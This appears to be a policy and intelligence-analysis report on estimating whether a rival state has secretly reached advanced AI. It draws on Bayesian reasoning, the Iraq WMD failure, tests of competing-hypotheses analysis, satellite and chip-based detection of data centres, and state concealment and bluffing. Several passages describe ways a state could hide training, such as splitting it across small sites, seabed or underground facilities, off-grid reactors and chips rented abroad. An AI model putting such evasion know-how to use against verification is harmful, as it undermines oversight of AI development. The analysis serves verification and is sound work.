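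The most important nuclear evidence was the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium, and every agency agreed that they could be used that way. But a likelihood ratio also depends on how likely Iraq was to want the tubes for another purpose. They were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in the 81-millimetre rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The army's conventional-weapons experts called their use in rockets "highly unlikely" without knowing the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

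The number of tubes should also have made analysts doubtful. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, pointed out that Iraq wanted enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run. Because the tubes suited rockets better than centrifuges, an analyst who considered both explanations should have used a likelihood ratio below one and counted the discovery slightly against a nuclear programme.

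Analysts also managed to count contrary evidence as support. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the army's experts called this a cover story. Probability theory does allow a denial to be incriminating, but at a price:

prior = P(denial) × posterior after a denial + P(no denial) × posterior after no denial

The prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, so if a denial would raise the probability, its absence must lower it. Analysts who think an Iraqi claim about rockets is evidence of centrifuges must accept that silence about rockets would have been evidence against them. If they would treat both as suspicious, they aren't learning anything from either.

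The biological case rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for germ weapons. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him refused to let the Americans do so. Between January 2000 and September 2001, an American military intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him. Three other sources supplied one report each. The American service declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, which the agencies then used in the Estimate. The Estimate attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", so readers couldn't see how much the case depended on Curveball.

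More reports from the same source can't remove the doubt about whether he is honest. Suppose there is one chance in five that he invents stories, that an inventor would be certain to tell this one, and that an honest source would tell it only if it were true. He is then at most five times as likely to tell the story if it is true as if it is false. His reports could raise a prior of 2 per cent to no more than about 9 per cent, however many he provided and however detailed they were.

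There were good reasons to suspect Curveball. In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the foreign service privately told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. Satellite images had already shown a wall where he said the trailers drove in and out. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them, and they kept believing him because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. But an engineer could have invented such descriptions, so they were weak evidence that he had seen the factories. He also said he was at a fatal accident in 1998, but travel records later showed that he was out of the country. The commission found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003.

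Mistakes in one part of the assessment spread to others, a process the commission called layering. A senior chemical weapons analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Analysts then concluded from satellite images of activity at ammunition depots that Iraq had enlarged its chemical stockpile in the past year, but they had assumed without proof that the activity involved chemical weapons. If a conclusion needs three steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only 34 per cent.

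Even the apparent increase in activity may have been an illusion. The agencies had more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know how much it had grown. They would have seen more trucks even if the number of trucks hadn't changed. Analysts tracking AI could make the same mistake if a government tripled the number of people watching Chinese laboratories and reports of breakthroughs then tripled.

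Better arithmetic would probably not have revealed that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, since only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions. It would have left analysts suspicious but much less confident, which is close to what the commission thought they should have been. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but analysts did say that they had leaned towards the worst case because a war was approaching. Doing so confuses how likely something is with how bad it would be. A government may sensibly prepare for a disaster it thinks unlikely, but the need to prepare doesn't make the disaster more likely.

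### Comparing five explanations

Many of the errors over Iraq came from testing one theory instead of comparing several. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, developed an eight-step method to prevent this, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and the relevant evidence in a matrix, with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. Evidence that fits every hypothesis can be dropped because it doesn't help choose between them. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, checks how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and names future observations that would change it.

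An analyst might fill in a matrix for the imaginary laboratory as follows. "Fits" means the observation would be unsurprising if that hypothesis were true, and "against" means it would be surprising.

| Observation | Real breakthrough | Bluff | Company exaggeration | Ordinary progress misread | Stolen or distilled model | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source reports that AI has replaced the research team | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
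| The laboratory stops publishing its methods | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| The system solves new, very hard problems that visitors bring | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Neutral | Yes |
| Private messages show engineers still choosing and running the experiments | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| A ministry secretly writes the company's announcement | Fits | Fits | Against | Against | Neutral | Yes |
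| Answers repeat the peculiar errors of one American model | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Yes |

The first two observations are the kind most likely to reach a newspaper, but they do not help distinguish between the hypotheses. A government would learn more by trying to obtain the engineers' private messages than by collecting another rumour.

The matrix also clarifies what goes into a likelihood ratio. The 3 per cent chance of receiving the source's report without a breakthrough is an average across the alternative explanations, weighted by how probable each is. The possibility of a bluff, for example, makes the report weaker evidence, because a rival that wanted to look stronger would arrange for such reports to arrive.

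Heuer's method calls for mutually exclusive hypotheses, and these five are not quite exclusive. A company could exaggerate the abilities of a stolen model, for example. "Stolen" also describes a model's origin rather than its abilities, since a stolen system that does the work of researchers is as capable as one the laboratory built itself. Separate matrices for the system's abilities and its origin would be safer.

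A more serious problem is that Heuer's scoring rule counts evidence against a hypothesis and ignores evidence for it. The repeated errors in the last row would be a strong hint of copying, but they would not affect the result because the row contains no "against".

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) does not include prior probabilities. An analyst who treats all five hypotheses as equally likely gives a real breakthrough a 20 per cent chance before seeing any evidence. A report that is ten times as likely if the breakthrough is real as if it is not would raise that to 71 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for an analyst who started at 2 per cent.

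### Does the method work?

Intelligence agencies taught the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for years with little evidence that it improved judgment. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the few tests on working analysts. The researchers recruited 50 people from a British intelligence organisation and randomly assigned half to a half-day of training in ACH, which they were then told to use. The others received no training and could work as they liked.

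Both groups of analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts had 12 pieces of evidence about the man, such as his language, and knew how common each was in every tribe. The correct answer under Bayes' rule was the Conda, the tribe with 30 per cent of the population. The man had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to it, compared with 31 per cent for the next most likely tribe.

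Nine of the 25 analysts with ACH training (36 per cent) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 per cent). Random guessing would give 25 per cent. The groups were too small to rule out a real improvement or decline of 20 percentage points, but the result does not support the belief that ACH makes analysts more accurate.

The analysts' written work helps explain the result. Only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the untrained. Someone who weighed the 12 clues perfectly but ignored the sizes would have judged the Acanda about as likely as the Conda, when the Acanda were actually the least likely tribe. Training did have some benefits. Twenty trained analysts considered how well each clue separated the tribes, compared with eight untrained analysts, and 15 checked whether their conclusion would survive a change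 in assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst.

But most of the trained group did not follow the method as taught. Only five relied solely on evidence against each tribe, while 19 combined evidence for and against. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course, and those who followed it strictly might have done better or worse. A defender of ACH could also object that real intelligence problems rarely come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That seems right for calculating probabilities, but a messy problem may also require analysts to come up with the hypotheses, which this task supplied.

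*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports on the probabilities that the analysts gave. The untrained group was slightly more accurate, and its probabilities were more consistent with one another. Both papers draw on the same experiment with the same analysts, so counting them as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake that people made with Curveball.

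Earlier experiments add only a little evidence. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among those with no experience of analysis. Other experiments used students or junior engineers, and some lacked a proper comparison group. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants showed no confirmation bias for ACH to correct, because they favoured evidence that might clear the suspect whether or not they used the method. Those who had to use it also apparently did not apply it properly.

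An ACH matrix may even encourage circular reporting. Dhami, Belton and colleagues note in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) that scoring evidence item by item discourages analysts from considering how the items depend on one another. A careless analyst could have given each of Curveball's reports its own row. On this evidence, ACH is worth using to list alternatives and decide what to look for next, but analysts should not take their final probabilities from it.

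### Finding a prior for something unprecedented

There are no past cases of AGI to count, so critics can reasonably object that if 2 per cent is a guess, so is 17 per cent.

Analysts can respond by trying a range of priors. With the same likelihood ratio of ten, the results are:

| Prior | After one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |
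| 10% | 53% | 92% |

Anyone who gave the claim less than about a 9 per cent chance before one such report should still think it more likely false than true afterwards. People with different priors below that level can therefore agree that a single second-hand source isn't enough to make the claim more likely than not, whatever probability their leaders might act on. They can also work out how much evidence would be enough. Reaching even odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of 49 from a prior of 2 per cent, and 999 from a prior of 0.1 per cent.

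This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the likelihood ratio is uncertain too. If the ratio could be between 3 and 30, and the prior between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the posterior could be between 0.3 and 77 per cent. Analysts would then do better to report that range than to pick a number in the middle.

Analysts can narrow the range by extrapolating trends. Released Chinese models appear to trail American ones by six to nine months. Suppose analysts see a 10 per cent chance that the rival has secretly closed that gap, and a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory at the frontier could automate its own research. Multiplying the two gives the 2 per cent prior, and anyone who disagrees can say which number is wrong. The prior also needs regular updating, because the 20 per cent figure should rise as AI takes over more of the work in known laboratories.

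Epoch AI's trend in training compute predicted DeepSeek's V3 fairly well, but a breakthrough might be the kind of event that departs from a trend.

A government can also check whose guesses have been good. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. Suppose two analysts had forecast whether a Chinese company would release a model as good as Kimi K3 by the end of July 2026. One did, so an analyst who said 10 per cent would score 0.81 and one who said 60 per cent would score 0.16, and lower scores are better. One question proves little, but after fifty a government would have some grounds for trusting one analyst's prior over another's. But skill at predicting next month's releases may not carry over to predicting AGI.

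Although AGI may be unprecedented, an agency could judge a new rumour of a secret AI breakthrough by how often earlier ones proved true. It could record every such report about a rival laboratory, check each against what the laboratory later released, and leave out of the count any it could not check. If one in forty of the rest turned out to be true, the agency could start from a 2.5 per cent chance that the next report was true, without estimating the chance of AGI from scratch. It would then adjust that figure for anything unusual about the new source.

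## What can be seen from outside: chips, power, buildings and people

Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, cooling, buildings and skilled people, and outsiders can look for all of these without the rival's help. A big project leaves far more to find than a small one, so analysts need some idea of how big a frontier training project has to be.

### The size of a training run

Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, about 25 times the estimate for the original GPT-4. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each one delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs:

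5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 14.5 million chip-days

A laboratory that wants the model in 100 days therefore needs about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, the site would draw about 200 megawatts. Sites of this size exist. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) reports that Google's data centre in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of computing equipment.

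A Chinese laboratory that used domestic chips would need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia needs 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 in Omaha, so the same training run would need about 300 megawatts before cooling. Export controls may therefore make a Chinese project easier to spot, as long as it relies on Chinese chips.

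The laboratory can use a smaller site if it trains for longer or finds a better training method. The table shows both effects, again at 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Efficiency of training method | Chips for 100 days | Power | Chips for one year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 145,000 | 200 MW | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| Three times better | 48,000 | 68 MW | 13,000 | 18 MW |
| Ten times better | 14,500 | 20 MW | 4,000 | 5.5 MW |

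*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. A laboratory that waited that long could train the same model with about as much power as 5,000 American homes use.

Better training methods also help the laboratory with the most chips to train an even stronger system. A government that worries mainly about the most capable system can therefore keep watching the largest sites. If it worries about a fixed ability, such as breaking into defended networks unaided, it has to watch progressively smaller sites each year.

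### Following the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 plants produce AI chips, and they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. The United States can do some of this without China's consent, because American companies design many of the chips that Chinese laboratories want.

China's own production is small by comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A major cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Buying that much memory secretly would be hard, so unusual orders for it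 are worth watching.

Smuggled chips are harder to count because the maker's accounts show a sale to somebody else. A reseller in a third country buys the chips, and they travel on to China under a false description. Analysts can look for resellers with no data centre of their own, or for a country that imports far more chips than its companies seem to use. A Chinese laboratory can also rent chips abroad over the internet. No chip then crosses the Chinese border, so the best evidence is probably the contract or the payments.

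All this makes China's total stock of chips hard to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its size an unanswered question and tries to count every chip the country has obtained by any means. A companion ChinaTalk article instead estimates how much computing power Chinese models and services would need. Its author was least sure of the 45,000 H100-equivalents he assigned to surveillance, industrial and military-related uses, since military AI leaves almost no public trace.

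If the true figure for those uses were a little over four times as high, the difference would be about 145,000, enough for the training run in the example. A national total can't rule out a hidden cluster if one of its entries could be that far wrong. Analysts also can't learn much about how chips are being used by counting how many someone owns, as in the dispute over DeepSeek's chips.

### Reading a data centre from above

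Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building, so cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for in a satellite image. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then study commercial satellite images and any permits. They distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together.

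They then estimate the power of the computing equipment (IT power) from the type, size and number of cooling units:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. The researchers multiply the IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, and usually by 1.4 for others, to get the peak power of the whole site. They estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the servers need. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

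Epoch's researchers counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Other estimates are less certain, because product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure, although the estimates Epoch could check fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. Epoch thinks that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On that basis, Horinger's 170 megawatts could be anything from about 120 to 240. Epoch tuned the model on some of the data it used for checking, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar designs. When the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single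 building.

Horinger shows how much an outsider can learn about a Chinese site. Epoch dated the start of construction to October 2023. It judged that three buildings were operating by August 2026 because it saw coloured smears where fans were turning, water vapour over cooling towers and cars parked outside. It estimated a total of 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling, one of which was not yet running. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch compared this estimate with the substation's 304 megawatts and the backup generators' 230. If Huawei's chips reached the same share of their theoretical speed as those in the example, and the buildings worked together, Horinger could complete the training run in about 180 days.

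Satellite images can also expose exaggeration. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center, which was supposed to have a gigawatt of capacity, had only 350 megawatts of cooling. A government could check a rival's claims about its computing power the same way.

Open sources cover AI sites in China much less thoroughly than those in the United States. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Globaïa's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in the database in September were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. Epoch looks mainly for large sites that companies have announced or journalists have noticed, so the 46 per cent figure is not the chance of finding a hidden one. Intelligence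 agencies, with their own satellites and intercepts, presumably know of more sites.

China builds some of its largest sites in plain view. Lebanon 24's *ستارغيت الصيني* reports that Al Jazeera's open-source investigators used satellite images to follow a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, that replaced farmland and a village in about 15 months. Envision, the company behind it, says the first phase has about 200 megawatts of power, the amount required in the example.

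### What a building does not reveal

A satellite image of a 200-megawatt data centre doesn't show what the chips are for. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions rather than to train models. Outsiders who saw only the finished building could easily take it for a training site, and the cooling towers would look the same if DeepSeek later decided to train models there.

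Outsiders often can't tell who is using the chips. Epoch notes that AI companies rent capacity from cloud providers under arrangements that are often secret. A laboratory could train or run a private model in an ordinary commercial data centre that also serves banks and online shops, without visibly changing the site.

A large training run also does not have to take place on one site. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 megawatts, which together could do the work of a single cluster of 100,000. They expect the penalty for splitting the work to be acceptable to a determined state, though nobody has publicly shown that it can train a frontier model across so many small sites. If the penalty were 30 per cent more chips, the example would need 26 sites. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes China's plan for a national network to pool computing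 across public and private data centres, which would give such a project an innocent explanation.

More sites also mean more chances for someone to notice one. If each of the 38 had an independent 5 per cent chance of attracting attention, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one did. But an analyst who noticed one would probably see a small data centre like hundreds of others, and would still have to connect it to the rest.

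A state that steals or copies a model leaves a much smaller footprint because it can skip the training run. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on using open sources to detect AI that has escaped human control, quotes a cybersecurity director who says that running a frontier-capable system takes at least eight to 16 chips, and 72 or more for some designs. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 72 chips draw about 100 kilowatts. Five hundred such installations would need 36,000 chips and about 50 megawatts, so a government would be more likely to notice a rival running the model at that scale.

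Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s on the seabed would be manageable, and that the heat would rarely show at the surface. Repairs would be difficult, however, because faults are frequent and many common ones need someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Construction would also attract attention, because only about 20 to 30 ships can lay suitable power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state would more probably build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

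### How detection fails as sites shrink

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examines the size at which each method of finding AI chips stops working. It divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that two of the proposals had no measures for finding undeclared chips.

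The other six all include satellites, and collectively they add aircraft, electricity records, intercepted communications, sensors for vibration and noise, whistleblowers, interviews and checks on where researchers work. A government can use satellites without permission. Aircraft need access to the rival's airspace, and getting electricity records normally requires a utility's help. Vibration sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about an underground building but can't be used to search a country.

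Network traffic is of limited use as evidence because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during a training run stay inside the building. Only downloads, software updates and occasional copies of the model need to enter or leave, and the laboratory can send those through ordinary channels or disconnect the cluster from the internet altogether.

Koopmanschap and Barten then follow the physical signs down to smaller and smaller sites.

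| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Visible cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | For power use, several hundred data centres, plus smelters and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a container | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

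A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has so much cooling equipment for its size. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, while in the United States cooling towers are common only on commercial buildings at least nine times that size. The cooling equipment at a site with a tenth of the computing power looks like a hospital's.

The best evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, though four sites are very few for setting a boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

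All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A state that wants to hide a site can generate its own electricity, put the cooling inside a factory that already gives off heat, or build underground. Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval reactors each produce tens to hundreds of megawatts, so a state with a nuclear navy has the technology to power a secret site off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

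Koopmanschap and Barten look for an upper limit in the sales figures. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That is a weak limit, since a million H100s would be enough for almost seven of the example clusters. Analysts may also know who owns a traced chip but not who uses it.

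Falling thresholds make the problem worse. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the 100-day version of the example will fit on 10,000 chips in about two and a half years, and the one-year version in about 15 months.

### Whether the decisive step has to be large

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that large projects are hard to hide. Satellite images show large data centres, their waste heat and the transmission lines that feed them, and according to the paper, probably no large data centre now runs on buried lines. Epoch AI likewise finds it hard to see how anyone could hide the massive chillers. The evidence supports both sources in the case of a single 200-megawatt site built from nothing. A rival would have to hide a year or more of construction as well as the finished building.

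But the decisive step might be an idea that takes few chips to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation into the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. It found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them or, measured by total computation, around 10²¹ operations. At the speed in the example, eight chips would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

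However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher cites research that found that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales. A laboratory that thinks it has found a route to AGI will probably have to test the idea on thousands of chips to find out whether it works.

China already has sites with thousands of chips, though, some of them on public maps. A laboratory could test its discovery in a well-known data centre, in a week it would otherwise have spent training its next chatbot. Foreign analysts would then learn nothing new from seeing a large building. A 200-megawatt site would attract suspicion if it were the first in a country with no AI industry, but not in a country that already had dozens. Large sites are also becoming more common, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site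 has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

The buildings that large projects need mostly can't be hidden, but that gives little reassurance about a rival that builds them openly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that governments can probably see a good deal of each other's projects while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. If efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, it could start to change within a few years.

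### What the researchers give away

If the decisive step is an idea, the best evidence of it may be the people who had it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence service to watch the most important ones. He suggests looking for hiring and chip rentals in financial records, intercepting communications and talking to people close to the researchers. He also recommends offering whistleblowers secure channels, rewards and asylum for their families. The American financial regulator already rewards whistleblowers with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

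Researchers who stop publishing are a traditional warning sign, but one case means little, because people change jobs, have children or join companies that guard their methods. Several cases in the same group are more informative. If 5 per cent of researchers in a speciality stop publishing in an ordinary year, analysts would expect one case in a group of 20, and the chance of six or more would be about one in 3,000. That calculation assumes that the researchers act independently. If their employer has banned publication to protect its products, all 20 may stop together. Analysts who watch hundreds of groups should also expect a few odd patterns by chance.

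When researchers stop publishing, it helps to find out where they went. If six specialists from rival companies stop publishing in the same months, move to the same city and have no visible employer, commercial secrecy is a poor explanation. Analysts would have more reason for suspicion if a ministry took over a laboratory's security, or if the laboratory's staff suddenly needed permission to travel. A company might take similar precautions after catching a thief, so analysts would need to check whether a theft came shortly before the changes.

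AI may weaken these signs. Scher expects AI systems to do more and more of the research, and a state can copy a system without hiring anyone, moving anyone to a new city or giving a disillusioned employee something to report. If the imaginary source is right that a system now does the researchers' work, the project would need few people.

### Evidence of a project and evidence of success

Nearly all these signs are about what goes into a project. They can show that a rival is trying to build advanced AI, and roughly on what scale, but not whether it has succeeded, because a failed training run uses as much electricity as a successful one.

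Finding a large site should raise an estimate of a rival's success only slightly, because a rival that hadn't succeeded might want one for ordinary business. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival that had succeeded would have a 90 per cent chance of owning a 200-megawatt site, and one that hadn't would have a 60 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, discovering the site multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, which raises a 2 per cent prior to 3 per cent. If analysts could instead be sure that no such site existed, the odds would fall to a quarter of their prior value and the estimate to 0.5 per cent. A search reliable enough to rule out a large site would therefore be more informative than the discovery of one.

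Evidence of success has to come from what the project produces. One measure Scher lists is testing a laboratory's models for gains that its known methods don't explain. Changes in a laboratory's spending could also help. If a system had replaced the research team, the laboratory might stop hiring researchers and buy every chip it could get, since each chip could run another experiment or another copy of the system.

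Each half of that pattern has an ordinary explanation. A company may stop hiring because it is short of money, or run out of chips because its product is popular, as Moonshot did within two days of releasing K3. A laboratory would be harder to explain if it had no new customers and let its research staff shrink, but kept buying chips and released better models at shorter intervals.

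## Deception: hiding a capability and faking one

A rival government that knows which signs foreign analysts look for can hide some and fake others. Concealment means hiding a capability that exists, and bluff means creating the impression of one that doesn't. A false impression can also come from an honest error. An engineer may believe his own inflated account of a demonstration, or investors may mistake the cost of one training run for a laboratory's whole budget, as many did with DeepSeek.

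Analysts also have to separate deception by a state from exaggeration by a company. A start-up that overstates what its model can do is trying to attract customers and investors, and it may fool its own government too. Foreign analysts who read the company's claims as a message from the state will misjudge both the government's intentions and the system's abilities. They would have better grounds for blaming the state if officials had drafted the claims or punished employees for contradicting them.

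### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis examined how states can learn about each other when any of them may lie. He distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture that the sender can manipulate, such as a speech, and a liar can often send it as easily as an honest state. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that an index is evidence observers believe because it is too difficult to fake or too integral to what the state is.

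A minister's announcement that his country has built AGI is a signal, which he could send even if it were false. The heat from a 200-megawatt data centre is an index, which is hard to fake, because nobody can produce that much heat without using the electricity. But the heat is evidence only of electricity use, not of what the electricity is used for, so analysts have to ask exactly which claim an index makes hard to fake.

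Bayes' rule can express this distinction. If a rival is equally likely to send a signal whether or not it has the capability, the likelihood ratio is one and the signal should not change an analyst's estimate. An index has a high ratio because few rivals without the capability could produce it.

States can manipulate indices too, and have reason to once they know what their rivals are counting. If a government learned that foreign analysts were counting cooling towers, it could build fake ones. Analysts with infrared images might notice that the towers were cold, and the government would then have to decide whether the deception was worth the cost of heating them.

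### When a state gains by hiding and when by showing

A state might hide advanced AI because it fears that a rival would bomb or sabotage the project, cut off its supply of chips, or copy the model. It might reveal the same system to deter an attack, gain prestige or attract investment. It may prefer secrecy while an attack could still stop the project, then want everyone to know once copies of the model are running in many places. If so, foreign governments would have little information about the project until it was harder to stop.

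Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine when states hide or reveal military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Revealing one may let rivals find a countermeasure, but rivals can't be impressed by a strength they don't know about. Green and Long argue that the political gains from revealing a capability can justify the risk in a long peacetime competition, whereas most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to do so. They expect states to reveal a capability more readily if it is not unique and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

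Their reasoning suggests that a state would treat an AI hacking system differently from a single flaw the system finds. A state that knows of one secret flaw in a rival's power grid should keep quiet, because the rival would repair it. If its AI finds a new flaw every week, the state can demonstrate one, because it will soon have another that the rival doesn't know about and can't repair.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long's article. He borrows an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, in plain view. American ships had far better missile technology, but it was inside the hull, so they looked weaker than they were. Holmes adds that crews who never practise with a secret weapon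 in realistic conditions may use it badly. A laboratory that lets only a dozen people use its best model would probably also be slow to find the model's faults.

Bluffing can benefit a state even when it deters nobody. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can disclose a little about a capability to make its competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand.

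### The missile gap

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles. By June two senior CIA analysts had accepted this claim as fact, according to the declassified history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). American politicians were already warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies projected the number of Soviet missile launchers for each of the next few years, and the Air Force projected higher numbers for the later years. American analysts eventually worked out the true figures.

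| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' projection | Air Force's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' projection of the Soviet intercontinental missile force for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Khrushchev's boasts contributed, but the analysts' strongest evidence was their own observation that the Soviet Union kept testing its first intercontinental missile, the SS-6. They assumed that it would deploy a missile it was testing so persistently. The tests were good evidence that the missile worked, but not of how many Moscow would build. The SS-6 was cumbersome and could not stay fueled for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

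Khrushchev's bluff was persuasive because part of it was true. A rival could bluff about AI in the same way, by demonstrating a real system and implying that it could run a million copies when it had enough chips for only a few hundred.

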